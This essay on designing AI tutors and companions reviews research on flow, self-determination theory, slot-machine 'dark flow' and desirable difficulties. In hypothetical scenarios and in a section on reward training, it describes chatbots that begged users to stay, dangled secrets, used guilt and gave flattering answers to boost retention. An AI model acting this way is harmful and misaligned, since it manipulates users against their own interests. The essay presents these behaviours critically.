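# Designing AI companions and tutors for challenge-matched engagement

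## What is challenge-matched engagement, and what are its alternatives?

Challenge-matched engagement is involvement in a task that is slightly harder than what a person can do easily, and that gets harder as the person improves. Good teachers and coaches aim for it. Whether conversational AI can produce it is now a practical question because many people study with chatbots and confide in them. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. In autumn 2025, 54% of teenagers in the United States told the Pew Research Center that they use AI for help with schoolwork (Angelo, 2026, *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*).

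A student has ten quadratic equations due tomorrow. She can factor x² + 5x + 6, but gets stuck when the coefficient of x² isn't 1. One system asks her to show where she stopped on 2x² + 7x + 3, gives a hint about where the 2 could come from, waits while she tries, and then sets a slightly harder equation with no hint. Another prints all ten solutions, and she copies them out in four minutes. A third awards points for every answer and counts her consecutive days of use. She may well spend more time with the third than with the other two combined, because it mostly sets equations she can already solve, which keeps the points coming, and warns her when she closes the app that she is about to lose her streak.

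A lonely user can encounter the same three designs. Suppose a man who knows nobody in his new city talks to a chatbot most evenings. A system that stretches him lets him talk, but also helps him work out what to write to the colleague who mentioned a climbing club, lets him rehearse the awkward part, and asks the next day how it went. A system that does everything for him offers sympathy at any hour, writes his replies to his sister, and agrees with his theory about why people at work are cold. A system designed to keep him talking responds to his "good night" by begging him to stay, or by hinting at a secret it will tell him only if he does.

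An AI that does everything for people invites passive consumption, in which they receive answers, comfort or content without producing, deciding or practising anything themselves. If it is also hard to leave, it invites compulsive use, which continues even though the person wants to stop or recognises that it is harming them. Either problem can occur without the other. The student who copies ten solutions and shuts her laptop has practised almost nothing, but she had no trouble leaving. Someone who plays chess against a chatbot until three in the morning, week after week, while trying to give it up, is using it compulsively, but he is thinking hard at every move. Both problems occur if the man in the new city spends four hours a night reading soothing messages and has twice tried to cut down.

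These problems also need different remedies. A time limit does nothing for a student who left after four minutes. The chess player wouldn't benefit from being asked for more effort, and a better-matched opponent might make it harder for him to stop. Receiving something ready-made isn't always a failure either, since a person who wants a train connection doesn't want a lesson in reading timetables. The right response depends largely on what the person came for, which a system often has to guess.

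### Companions, tutors and the measurement of engagement

An AI companion is a conversational AI made or used for a continuing social or emotional relationship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) lists friendship, mentorship, family ties and romance as examples. Companies market some apps for this purpose, and *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. But people also form attachments to general assistants and ask companion apps for practical advice, so *Digital Companionship* (2025) suggests a continuum of use rather than two separate kinds of product. By late 2026, companions and assistants increasingly ran on the same underlying software. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) attributes the remaining difference to a companion's relational purpose and the settings that serve it.

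The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an act the governor approved in October 2025, draws a legal line on this continuum. It covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice-operated speakers. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its maker intended, a general assistant that remembers its users and chats about their day could plausibly fall under the act.

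An AI tutor is a conversational AI meant to help a person learn rather than complete the task for them. Tutoring software is much older than chatbots, but most earlier systems were problem sets that adapted to the student and gave hints. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "conversational" for systems that hold natural dialogue with learners and can respond to their questions and misconceptions as they arise. It also notes that many current tutors rely on a general language model's default behaviour, plus some written instructions. A tutor and a service that completes homework may therefore use the same model and differ only in a few lines of instructions.

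"Engagement" is the most ambiguous of these words. Educational researchers use it for a student's interest in a subject, for attendance and homework, for positive or negative feelings about school, and for mental effort. In *The ICAP Framework*, the educational psychologists Chi and Wylie (2014) note that studies of learning software often count students as engaged if they are paying attention, which is a very low standard. Companies usually mean how long people stay, how many messages they send and how often they come back.

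None of these numbers measures what the person gained. Someone may spend an hour practicing, or spend it trying and failing to leave. A high message count may come from a student explaining her reasoning line by line, or from one who keeps typing "next". Return visits may show that a product is useful, but a student who comes back every evening because she can no longer start her homework alone produces the same figure as one who comes back for harder problems. Companies still give return visits weight. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. In the same post, it wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as evidence that the product is useful.

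Companies have a commercial reason to keep using such measures. They compare versions of a product through A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users receive different versions. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these tests probably focus on retention and engagement, because helpfulness is harder to measure and less directly connected to quarterly earnings. This is an inference from how software companies generally work, unsupported by an inside account of any company's tests, but the incentive it describes is real.

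### Ideas from psychology and education

Flow is a state of deep, enjoyable absorption in an activity. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi introduced the idea in 1975, after becoming curious about painters who kept working without regard for food or sleep. His theory gives three conditions for flow: clear goals, immediate feedback, and a balance between perceived challenge and perceived skill. Too much challenge brings anxiety, and too little brings boredom. The theory is an obvious starting point for designing software that holds attention through effort, but how well the evidence supports it and whether flow indicates growth need separate treatment.

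The zone of proximal development, an idea the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky developed in the early 1930s, is the range of tasks that a learner can do with help but not alone. Unlike flow, it concerns ability rather than experience. For the student above, x² + 5x + 6 lies below the zone, 2x² + 7x + 3 lies inside it, and a university course in analysis lies beyond it, since no amount of help would get her through it tonight. Vanacore and colleagues say that human tutors keep students in the zone by adjusting how much support they give, so that tasks are neither boring nor too hard. When a student gets stuck, a tutor may do the part she can't and leave her the rest.

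Success inside the zone depends, by definition, on help, so it does not show the student's unaided performance, meaning how well she does later without the AI. A tutor that never withdraws its hints could keep her succeeding indefinitely at tasks she cannot do alone. The idea applies to the lonely user only by analogy, because Vygotsky was writing about children's development and learning. Writing to one colleague may be within the user's reach with some rehearsal, and hosting a dinner for ten may not be, but it is harder to judge whether a social task falls in the zone than whether an equation does.

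The terms of self-determination theory fit companions better. Its founders, Ryan and Deci (2022), hold in *Self-Determination Theory* that people everywhere need autonomy, competence and relatedness to grow and stay well, and that thwarting any of these needs noticeably harms them. Autonomy means acting with a sense of choice and endorsing what one does. Competence means feeling effective, especially at things that take some mastering, and relatedness means having meaningful connections with others.

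Ryan and Deci distinguish autonomy from independence. A person who willingly depends on a partner is still autonomous, so reliance on an AI companion does not by itself prove harm, and one has to ask whether the user endorses it. Ryan and Deci also contrast autonomous motivation with controlled motivation, in which people act under pressure. The pressure can be external, from rewards and punishments, or internal, as when someone acts to avoid guilt. A streak counter applies external pressure, while a chatbot's message that it will be sad if the user leaves creates internal pressure through guilt. Both can increase hours of use, but according to the theory, both also reduce the user's autonomy.

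Chi and Wylie's ICAP scheme grades what learners do with their material as interactive, constructive, active or passive.

| Mode | What the learner does | Example with a text | Supposed effect on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Receives information and does nothing else visible with it | Reading silently | Stores new facts in isolation |
| Active | Handles the material with focused attention | Underlining key sentences | Connects new facts to old ones |
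| Constructive | Produces ideas that go beyond the material | Explaining it in one's own words | Infers new knowledge |
| Interactive | Exchanges such ideas with a partner, in frequent turns | Asking and answering questions with a partner | Infers from the partner's ideas as well |

The ICAP hypothesis is that learning deepens with each step down the table. Chi and Wylie illustrate the lowest level of engagement with a pupil who had read about blood clotting. She could repeat that platelets form a scab to protect a cut, but when asked for her own theory of healing, she still gave her old belief that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals.

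Chi and Wylie accept a computer as a partner in the bottom row, but they require both sides to contribute ideas that go beyond the material and beyond what the other has said. Much conversation with chatbots does not meet this definition. A student who picks an answer from a menu is only active, and so is one who just agrees while the other party supplies nearly all the substance. A student who requests an essay, then types "good" and "longer please", has not constructed anything, even over several turns.

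The grading relies on visible behaviour, which Chi and Wylie defend as a good but imperfect proxy. A silent reader may be thinking hard, and a student told to summarise a page may just delete some sentences and copy the rest. To know which mode a student is in, someone has to read what she wrote, not just count her messages. The scheme is also about learning school subjects, and it has no counterpart for friendship or consolation, where receiving comfort may sometimes be what a person needs.

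### How a reward shapes a language model

The AI companions and tutors discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that generate text one small piece at a time. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This makes the model fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but does not settle how it should respond to a student who wants the answer to a homework question. To shape those responses, developers commonly add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model generates replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward or training signal, and the training program adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring replies more likely.

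Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose a model answers a student's request with a full solution half the time and with a question about her first step the other half. Students rate the solution 4.5 out of 5 on average and the question 3, so the overall average is 3.75. Training raises that average by making the solution more frequent, and when the model gives it nine times in ten, the average reaches 4.35. Now suppose the developers instead reward the student's score on a test taken one week later without the tool, and students average 60% after receiving solutions and 75% after answering questions. The same training then makes the question more frequent. If the reward were minutes in the app, training might favour a different reply, perhaps one that ends by promising a surprise after five more exercises.

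Training raises whatever score the developers supply, even if that score doesn't reflect what they intended. A model can therefore learn to discourage people from leaving, without anyone having planned it, if such replies score well. Developers cannot have a person score every reply, so they often collect human judgements on a sample, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. This adds another approximation, because the predictions can differ from the human judgements, which are themselves an imperfect measure of the user's benefit.

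Users' approval in the moment is a tempting training reward because it is easy to collect and arrives immediately. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that an update earlier that year had made ChatGPT too agreeable, so that it sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what would help. The company withdrew the update, changed how it uses feedback, and said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness. A/B tests can reintroduce the problem even when the training rewards are sound. If a company trains several versions and releases whichever one retains the most users, it has still selected for retention.

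Rewards closer to a person's actual benefit tend to come later and cost more to measure. A tutor's developers can at least test students a week later with the tool switched off, but there is no test that simple for the man in the new city. In a month he might feel better, have joined the climbing club, need the chatbot more than before, or all three, and the developers would have to decide which to count.

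## Does matching challenge to skill produce flow, and does flow show growth?

If absorption were a sign of improvement, developers could use it as a quick substitute for delayed tests. They could ask the algebra student, as she closes her laptop, whether she had lost track of time. Csikszentmihalyi's theory gives some reason to hope for this, because it ties the pleasure of absorption to work at the edge of one's ability. But this would require both that well-matched challenge produces flow and that people in flow are getting better at something. The evidence for both claims is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests.

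### The channel between boredom and anxiety

Csikszentmihalyi described three conditions for flow (clear goals, immediate feedback, and a balance of perceived challenge and skill) and also how it feels. *A Scoping Review of Flow Research* (Peifer, Wolters and colleagues, 2022) lists six features of the experience. People in flow concentrate fully on the task, and their actions and their awareness of acting merge. They feel in control, lose their self-consciousness, and misjudge how much time has passed. They also find the activity rewarding in itself, so they would carry on without pay or praise. Csikszentmihalyi called this feature autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal".

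Csikszentmihalyi's first model of flow, from 1975, is a graph of challenge against skill. Flow lies in a diagonal channel where the two roughly match, with anxiety above it and boredom below.

The slope of that channel connects flow with growth. A student who has just learned to solve equations like 2x² + 7x + 3 = 0 may find a page of them absorbing. Thirty equations later, she is quicker, and the same page is so easy that it bores her. Only something harder, perhaps equations with fractions, will absorb her again, so wanting to enjoy herself gives her a reason to learn skills she doesn't have yet. If this is how people behave, someone who keeps finding flow in an activity must keep improving at it.

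Taken literally, the channel also includes people with little skill doing trivial things, such as a tired person sorting socks, which few people would call an optimal experience. Later versions of the model therefore require challenge and skill to be high as well as balanced, and they predict apathy where both are low. "High" in this research usually means above the person's own average, so a beginner can meet the requirement.

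Both versions concern perceived challenge and skill. A tutor estimates a student's actual ability, but the student may believe she can do much more or less. A system could therefore set a problem that exactly matches her ability and still miss the balance the theory describes.

### How strong is the link between balance and flow?

In a 2015 meta-analysis of 28 studies, Fong, Zaleski and Leach found a moderate correlation between challenge-skill balance and flow, and a smaller one between balance and intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Balance was one of the more robust predictors of flow, along with clear goals and a sense of control. But the correlations were weaker at work and in education, which matters most for tutors. They were also weaker in individualistic cultures, in studies where people gave reports when prompted during their day, and in studies where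 they described a particular occasion instead of a general tendency. People apparently see a closer link between balance and flow when they generalise about themselves than when they report on what they have just been doing.

Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, point out that all 28 studies relied on people's own ratings of difficulty and skill. Some researchers even take the rating of balance from the same questionnaire that supplies the flow score, so part of the correlation is built in. The wording is also a problem, because few people who rate a task as "too hard" would say they would have enjoyed it less at the right level. Flow theorists have also never specified what a balance is. Csikszentmihalyi wrote of a "50/50 balance", which could mean that half of all attempts succeed, or that the person feels the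 odds are even. A tutor's designer would need to know which, because a student who gets half her equations right may feel that she is failing.

Researchers also haven't settled on how to measure flow. Abuhamdeh (2020), in *Investigating the "Flow" Experience*, reviewed 42 studies published over five years and found 24 different ways of measuring it. Seventeen of the studies left out enjoyment, although Csikszentmihalyi considered it essential. Many averaged answers about the state, such as whether the person had concentrated totally, with answers about its supposed causes, such as whether the goals had been clear. Researchers who do this can't test whether clear goals lead to flow, because their measure of flow already includes clear goals.

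Abuhamdeh also objects to treating flow as a matter of degree. The climbers, chess players and artists whom Csikszentmihalyi interviewed were describing rare moments they remembered as landmarks. Most questionnaires instead give everybody a score from low to high, and to Abuhamdeh "low flow" makes as little sense as "mild rage". The reason for this practice is practical. Flow is uncommon, especially in a laboratory, where people do an unfamiliar task while being evaluated, so researchers who counted only full flow would collect very few cases. Researchers who do set a threshold often set it low. Classifying moments as flow when challenge and skill are both above average often puts a quarter or more of daily life in flow, and one study of people who had just exercised classified 54% of them as having been in flow.

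For the milder and much more common state, Abuhamdeh prefers an older term, task involvement, which means how much someone concentrates on and becomes absorbed in an activity. He would measure enjoyment and interest separately. Most of the experiments described below measure degrees of absorption, so by his standard they are about task involvement, even if they are titled as studies of flow. They are therefore weaker evidence about Csikszentmihalyi's peak moments but arguably more relevant to software, since people are unlikely to remember an ordinary evening with a tutor or companion as a high point.

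Cutting and colleagues controlled the difficulty themselves instead of relying on players' ratings of balance. They built a board game in which two players move pieces across hexagonal tiles and collect coins, with a computer opponent programmed to steer toward a chosen final score instead of a win. Before each move, the program simulates thousands of ways the game could continue and picks a move that should bring the result close to the target. The researchers randomly assigned 311 people to opponents programmed for a draw, a 15-point win by the human, or a 15-point loss by the human. A typical score was about 30. The opponents produced the intended results, and the players didn't notice the manipulation. Neither enjoyment nor engagement differed significantly among the three groups.

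Each round lasted only two or three minutes, so boredom and discouragement had little time to build. The best difficulty setting might also not have been among the three tested, as the researchers concede. Still, they registered their hypotheses before the experiment, and a theory this widely applied should probably have predicted some difference between losing heavily and drawing.

The few earlier studies that compared objective difficulty with individual skill have conflicting results. Cutting and colleagues cite one in which people enjoyed online chess most when the two sides had about equal material. Children learning to read were as engaged when they succeeded 60% of the time as when they succeeded 80% of the time. In a large online maths game, people played longer the easier it was. A follow-up to the maths study found a peak at medium difficulty only when players had deliberately chosen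 their own difficulty setting. This would fit self-determination theory's emphasis on autonomy, although choosing a level also tells players how hard the game will be, which alone could change how they respond to failure.

The maths game also shows a risk of using playing time as a training signal, because a system trained to maximise it there would have learned to set easier sums.

### Flow without skill

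A newer theory explains absorption without reference to skill. In *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022) propose that flow rises with the mutual information between the means and the end of a goal-directed activity, written I(M;E). This is how much learning the outcome of the means is expected to reduce uncertainty about the end. In a darts game with a prize for hitting the bullseye, hitting the bullseye is the means and the prize is the end. Mutual information is high when the player has no idea beforehand whether she will get the prize but knows for certain once the dart has landed. It is zero when the prize is as likely after a miss as after a hit.

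Their main test was the "tile game". A grey tile appears on a screen, and the player tries to press the spacebar before it vanishes. If she presses in time, the tile changes colour, which counts as a hit. She then gets either a ten-cent jackpot or nothing, and her chance of the jackpot depends on whether she hit the tile. The experimenters set the rate of hits and told players the chance of a jackpot after a hit and after a miss.

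Uncertainty has a standard measure, entropy, whose unit is the bit. For an outcome that has probability p and otherwise fails to happen, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An even chance gives 1 bit, the maximum, and a certainty gives 0. The mutual information is the uncertainty about the jackpot before the player sees whether she hit the tile, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

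I(M;E) = H(E) − H(E|M).

Suppose players hit half the tiles, and the chance of a jackpot is 0.9 after a hit and 0.1 after a miss. The overall chance of a jackpot is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. After either a hit or a miss, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, because H(0.9) = H(0.1) ≈ 0.47. The mutual information is therefore about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the chances are instead 0.6 and 0.4, the initial uncertainty is still 1 bit, but about 0.97 bits remain, so the mutual information drops to about 0.03 bits. The player still hits as many tiles and wins as much money on average, but knowing whether she hit a tile now barely helps her predict whether she will win the jackpot.

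| Tiles hit | Jackpot chance after a hit | Jackpot chance after a miss | Average winnings per tile | I(M;E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5 cents | 1.00 bit |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 cents | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 cents | 0.03 bits |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.4 cents | 0.36 bits |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.6 cents | 0.36 bits |

The theory's predictions differ from common sense in the last two rows. The theory predicts that someone who hits 80% of the tiles will be as absorbed as someone who hits 20%, despite winning nearly three times as much.

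In the first two experiments, with 365 and 249 participants, reported flow rose with I(M;E) over its whole range. In the second, players also reacted faster and more consistently when I(M;E) was higher, which suggests that they were paying closer attention. Ratings of whether the difficulty was "just right" were unrelated to I(M;E) in the first experiment and fell slightly as it rose in the second, so the balance of challenge and skill can't explain why flow increased with I(M;E).

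Skill hardly affected how the players did. The program set in advance which tiles would vanish after a quarter of a second, too fast for almost anyone, and which would last three quarters of a second, which is easy. Players felt they were just in time or just too late.

Further experiments ruled out other explanations. The researchers compared a game in which every miss cost two cents, a game in which misses cost nothing, and a game in which a miss had an even chance of either result. The mixed game has the highest mutual information, because the tile's colour after a miss also shows whether the miss cost money. Players found it the most absorbing, even though it penalised them more often than the game with free misses. In another experiment, some people played the tile game and others watched it. Mutual information predicted flow only among the players, which suggests that informative events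 produce flow only when the person is doing something to bring them about.

However, people don't need to be doing an activity well to experience flow. In the last experiment, 397 people played two hand games against a computer that chose at random, so neither effort nor attention could improve their results. Rock, Paper, Scissors has three equally likely outcomes and a mutual information of 1.58 bits. Odds vs. Evens, in which players guess whether two numbers will add up to an odd or an even total, has 1 bit. Players reported more flow and enjoyment in Rock, Paper, Scissors. The games also differ in other ways, including the number of choices and the possibility of a draw, so this comparison is less controlled than those within the tile game. Still, players reported different levels of flow in two games that they could not get better at.

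A slot machine is an extreme case of high mutual information, and Melnikoff and colleagues use it as an example. The player has very little idea what she will win until the reels stop, and then she knows exactly. They also speculate that absorption helps people learn which actions lead to which results, by holding their attention where there is something to find out. If so, the slot machine exploits a useful tendency, because every spin renews the uncertainty but its result teaches the player nothing that would help with the next one.

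The theory's proponents acknowledge its limits and don't claim that mutual information is the only source of flow. The value of mutual information also depends on what a person takes the means and the end to be, which is clear for a tile and a jackpot but would be guesswork for a lonely man's conversation with a chatbot. They measured flow by asking how immersive, engaging, engrossing and addictive a game was, with "absorbing" replacing "addictive" in the last two experiments. Fifty rounds of pressing a spacebar for pennies may produce task involvement in Abuhamdeh's sense, but is unlikely to produce the state in which painters forgot to eat.

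Even so, the result matters to anyone who designs a study app. When a student has an even chance of solving an equation and her answer is marked immediately, the outcome is uncertain and her action reveals it. The same is true when she presses a button to open a box containing a random number of points. Both activities could absorb her, and a questionnaire about absorption would not distinguish between them.

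### Dark flow at the slot machine

Gamblers call this state "the zone". Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, call it "dark flow" because players enjoy the absorption while they lose money and lose track of time. Csikszentmihalyi himself warned that seeking flow could become addictive and leave people unwilling to face the ambiguities of ordinary life.

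Dixon and colleagues compared single-line and multiline slot machines. On a single-line machine, the player bets on one row of symbols, and most spins end in silence. On a multiline machine, she spreads her bet over up to twenty lines, and some of them often pay out a little. If she bets 20 cents and gets 15 back, she has lost 5 cents, but the machine still plays its winning sounds and animations. The researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

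The researchers recruited regular slot players in the lobby of an Ontario casino and analysed data from 136 of them. Each player made 250 spins on a multiline game and 250 on a single-line game, using a simulator inside a real slot machine cabinet. Every spin cost 20 cents, and both games returned 92.4% of the money bet over the session. The multiline game had 33 real wins and 49 disguised losses, so 82 of its 250 spins ended in a celebration. The single-line game had 13 wins, which were larger on average. To measure excitement, a hidden sensor recorded how hard players pressed the button for the next spin. They pressed about as hard after a disguised loss as after a small win, and harder than after an ordinary loss. About three quarters of the players preferred the multiline game.

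After each game, the players rated statements such as "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me". Players with more severe gambling problems tended to have higher dark flow scores. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), the correlation was 0.57 for the multiline game and 0.49 for the single-line game. Dark flow in the multiline game also correlated with symptoms of depression (0.51). Dixon and colleagues suggest that some depressed people gamble because frequent, unpredictable rewards keep them from brooding. Some problem gamblers had told them that playing was the only time they did not think about the sadness in their lives.

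These correlations can't show whether absorption leads to gambling problems or whether people with such problems are more easily absorbed. The researchers also aimed to recruit many problem gamblers, so the figures do not describe slot players in general. In a later experiment with 110 gamblers, researchers from the same laboratory interrupted play every 50 spins to ask what they were thinking about. Dark flow was only slightly higher in the multiline game, at 1.42 against 1.32 on a scale from 0 to 4. Its correlations with problem gambling fell to between 0.2 and 0.25, and the link with depression did not reappear. The researchers suspect that the interruptions broke the flow. This is plausible, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

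It is better established that people can be deeply absorbed in a game that gives them nothing to master. A slot machine meets two of Csikszentmihalyi's conditions for flow, a clear goal and immediate feedback, although the feedback is misleading when a loss is presented as a win. But it offers no challenge that skill could meet. A study app that plays a fanfare whenever a student solves an equation she could already solve last month is similar, although it takes her time rather than her money.

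### Flow and problem gaming

Video games are a closer comparison for most software because they usually demand skill. Earlier research found that gamers who experienced more flow also tended to have more symptoms of gaming disorder, such as losing control over how much they play or continuing despite harm. In *Flowing in the net of disordered gaming*, Burleigh, Footitt and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of flow account for this link. They gave 565 players of role-playing games, aged 12 to 68, five questions about flow and four about symptoms of disorder.

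The study used network analysis, which treats each question as a point and draws a line between two points if their answers are still related after allowing for all the other answers. The method also shrinks very weak lines to zero, so a missing line doesn't prove there is no relationship. The flow questions and the disorder questions formed separate clusters with weak connections between them. The strongest line in the network, at 0.49, joined enjoyment and positive challenge. The general experience of flow and losing track of time did most to connect the clusters. Challenge had almost no link to any symptom, and people who got more enjoyment from gaming reported slightly fewer serious problems in their lives because of it.

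Burleigh and colleagues conclude that flow and disordered gaming are distinct but related, and that designers could encourage enjoyment and challenge without adding much risk. This would support challenge-matched engagement, but the links behind the conclusion are weak. The strongest link between the flow and disordered gaming clusters was 0.13. Continuing to play despite harm had a link of 0.07 to loss of time and 0.06 to enjoyment, a difference too small to justify calling loss of time risky and enjoyment safe.

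The flow scale was also weak. Its internal consistency, a measure of how strongly the answers to its questions correlate, was 0.56, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. One of its five questions originally asked about a sense of control, as Csikszentmihalyi's theory would require, but was revised to ask about losing control, which is close to a symptom of the disorder. Because the researchers analysed answers from a single point in time, they couldn't tell whether flow comes before problems, follows them or has nothing to do with causing them. The study gives a reason to ask about time loss and challenge separately instead of adding them into one score, but it can't support a rule for deciding whose absorption is harmful.

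### Performing well and learning

This leaves open whether flow goes with growth in activities where people can improve. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between flow states and performance* (Harris, Allen and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of sport and computer games that had measured performance objectively. People who reported more flow performed better, with an average correlation of 0.31, so flow and performance share about 10% of their variation.

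None of the studies could test the direction of causation. Flow may improve performance, for instance by focusing attention, but performing well may also make people feel that they were in flow. Harris and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which people who received made-up praise for their performance on a tracking task rated themselves as having been more focused and more confident, regardless of how well they had done. A tutor that praises everything could presumably raise its students' flow scores in the same way.

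Performing well on a given day is also different from improving. One study in the review followed nine students through 40 runs of a driving game over eight sessions. Their driving got better, but their average flow did not change. Flow in a given run was higher when the run went unusually well for them and lower when it went unusually badly. With nine people this is only suggestive, but the channel model predicts it if difficulty rises along with skill. It means that a steady level of flow is little indication of how fast someone is learning.

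The best evidence that flow contributes to growth is less direct. In studies of marathon runners, flow during the race predicted the wish to keep running but not finishing times. Runners who had experienced more flow in training ran better races, perhaps because they trained more. Flow may therefore build skill by bringing people back to practise. This works only if the activity they return to gives them practice. Slot machine players also return, but playing doesn't build their skill.

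The practice that feels best often doesn't teach the most. In the 1990s the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower and more error-prone but help people remember more later. Examples include spreading study over several days and recalling a text instead of rereading it.

An experiment published by Rohrer and Taylor in 2007 shows how large the reversal can be. College students learned to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. Some practised one kind of solid at a time, and others practised all four in mixed order. During practice, the one-at-a-time group got 89% of the problems right and the mixed group got 60%. On a test a week later, the one-at-a-time group got 20% right and the mixed group got 63%. Students who work through a block of problems of one kind know in advance which formula to use, so they never practise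 choosing it, as the test required.

Students are poor judges of how much they are learning while they study. Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had one group read a passage four times and another read it once and then recall it three times. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered more (83% against 71%). After a week, the rereaders remembered less (40% against 61%), although they had been more confident that they would remember the passage.

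Neither experiment measured flow, so the link between flow and desirable difficulties is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Csikszentmihalyi's description of flow includes a sense of control, and fluency of performance is one of the two underlying dimensions of the Flow Short Scale, which is among the most widely used flow questionnaires. The students who got 89% right during practice would very probably have scored higher on this scale than those who got 60%, and a developer who chose between the two exercises by their flow scores would then have chosen the less effective one.

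Matching challenge to skill is still useful. A difficulty is desirable only if the student can overcome it, and she learns as little from an equation she has no idea how to begin as from one she can solve without effort. But the level of difficulty that absorbs her most may be somewhat easier than the level she learns most from, and a tutor needs evidence about her answers as well as her mood to find the second.

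A report of flow can show only that a student was absorbed and, if the questions cover it, that she enjoyed herself. That is worth knowing, since bored students will soon stop using a tutor, even one that teaches well. To find out whether she learned, the tutor's developers would still have to give her some equations a week later with the tool switched off. If she does well on them, a low flow score is no reason to make the practice smoother. For the man in the new city, an absorbing conversation is even weaker evidence of growth. He may have lost track of time while working out what to write to his colleague, or while waiting to hear the secret the chatbot had promised him, and he could truthfully answer the flow questions the same way in either case.

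## What separates absorbing growth from compulsive use?

Absorption can accompany both growth and compulsion. Telling them apart requires asking why people keep coming back, whether they could stop, and how their use affects the rest of their lives. Motivation psychologists and addiction clinicians have studied these questions, mostly in athletes, gamblers and gamers. Their answers overlap a good deal, but they disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word for chatbot use.

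### Satisfied and frustrated needs

Self-determination theory holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness, and it distinguishes an unsatisfied need from a frustrated one. The man in the new city has few friends because he has just arrived, so his need for relatedness is unsatisfied. If his colleagues fell silent whenever he sat down with them, they would frustrate that need. In a 2013 article, Vansteenkiste and Ryan compared people to plants, which stop growing without water but die sooner if somebody douses them with salt water. In a 2015 study of more than 1,000 students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues found that need satisfaction mainly predicted well-being, while need frustration mainly predicted symptoms of depression.

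An app can satisfy one need while frustrating another. A streak counter may make the algebra student feel competent but also feel that she has to open the app tonight. A questionnaire that measured only her sense of competence would not detect this pressure.

The theory also explains how people can get stuck on something that satisfies them. In *Glued to Games* (2011), Rigby and Ryan argued that video games meet needs more quickly and reliably than ordinary life does. A player who also enjoys his job and sees his friends can stop without losing much, but a player who has neither goes back to the unmet needs he was escaping. He then plays to avoid feeling bad, which is a form of internal pressure, and while he plays, he does nothing to improve his work or friendships. As a result, the rest of his life meets his needs even less well compared with the game, which makes it harder to stop.

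By this reasoning, the same chatbot could be easy for one user to leave and very hard for another. What happens during the visits also matters. If the lonely man uses the chatbot to write to his colleague and then joins the climbing club, the shortage shrinks, and the pull of the chatbot should weaken. If the chatbot only soothes him, the shortage remains. Compensating for an unmet need is only a risk factor, though, and many people lean on something for a few bad weeks and then drop it.

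The evidence from chatbots so far fits this account but doesn't confirm it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Emotional dependence was associated with loneliness, and excessive reliance on AI for thinking with academic stress and frustrated needs. But almost all the studies were surveys, mostly at a single point in time, so they can't show whether the loneliness came first. The influence may well run both ways. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that reported effects in both directions between loneliness and chatbot use.

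### Harmonious and obsessive passion

A devoted violinist is hard to drag away from her practice, but few people would call that a problem. In 2003 the psychologist Robert Vallerand and his colleagues proposed a distinction that explains why. They define passion as a strong inclination toward an activity that someone loves, values, spends a lot of time on, and regards as part of who they are.

A person with a harmonious passion for an activity, such as playing the violin, has taken it up freely and can fit it around the rest of her life. She can skip a day when her sister visits without spending the visit thinking about the violin. A person with an obsessive passion feels that he has to play, often because his self-esteem or other people's acceptance has come to depend on it. He plays when he should be working, feels guilty about it, and is restless when he can't play.

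In a survey of 222 people who played online role-playing games, Lafrenière, Vallerand and colleagues (2009) found that harmonious and obsessive passion were both associated with positive feelings during play, but only obsessive passion was also associated with negative feelings, problematic behaviour and physical complaints. Przybylski, Weinstein and colleagues (2009) surveyed more than 1,300 players and found more obsessive passion among those whose needs went unmet in daily life, as Rigby and Ryan's argument would predict. Obsessive passion was linked to longer hours, less enjoyment and more tension after play, and harmonious passion to more enjoyment and energy. Both surveys relied on self-reports from a single occasion, so an unhappy period could have produced the obsessive passion, tension and unmet needs together.

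People with an obsessive passion can still be gaining skill. A chess player who can't stop at three in the morning, for example, may be getting better at chess. Among drama students and basketball players, Vallerand's group found that harmonious and obsessive passion were both associated with more deliberate practice, which in turn was associated with better performance.

### Wanting without liking

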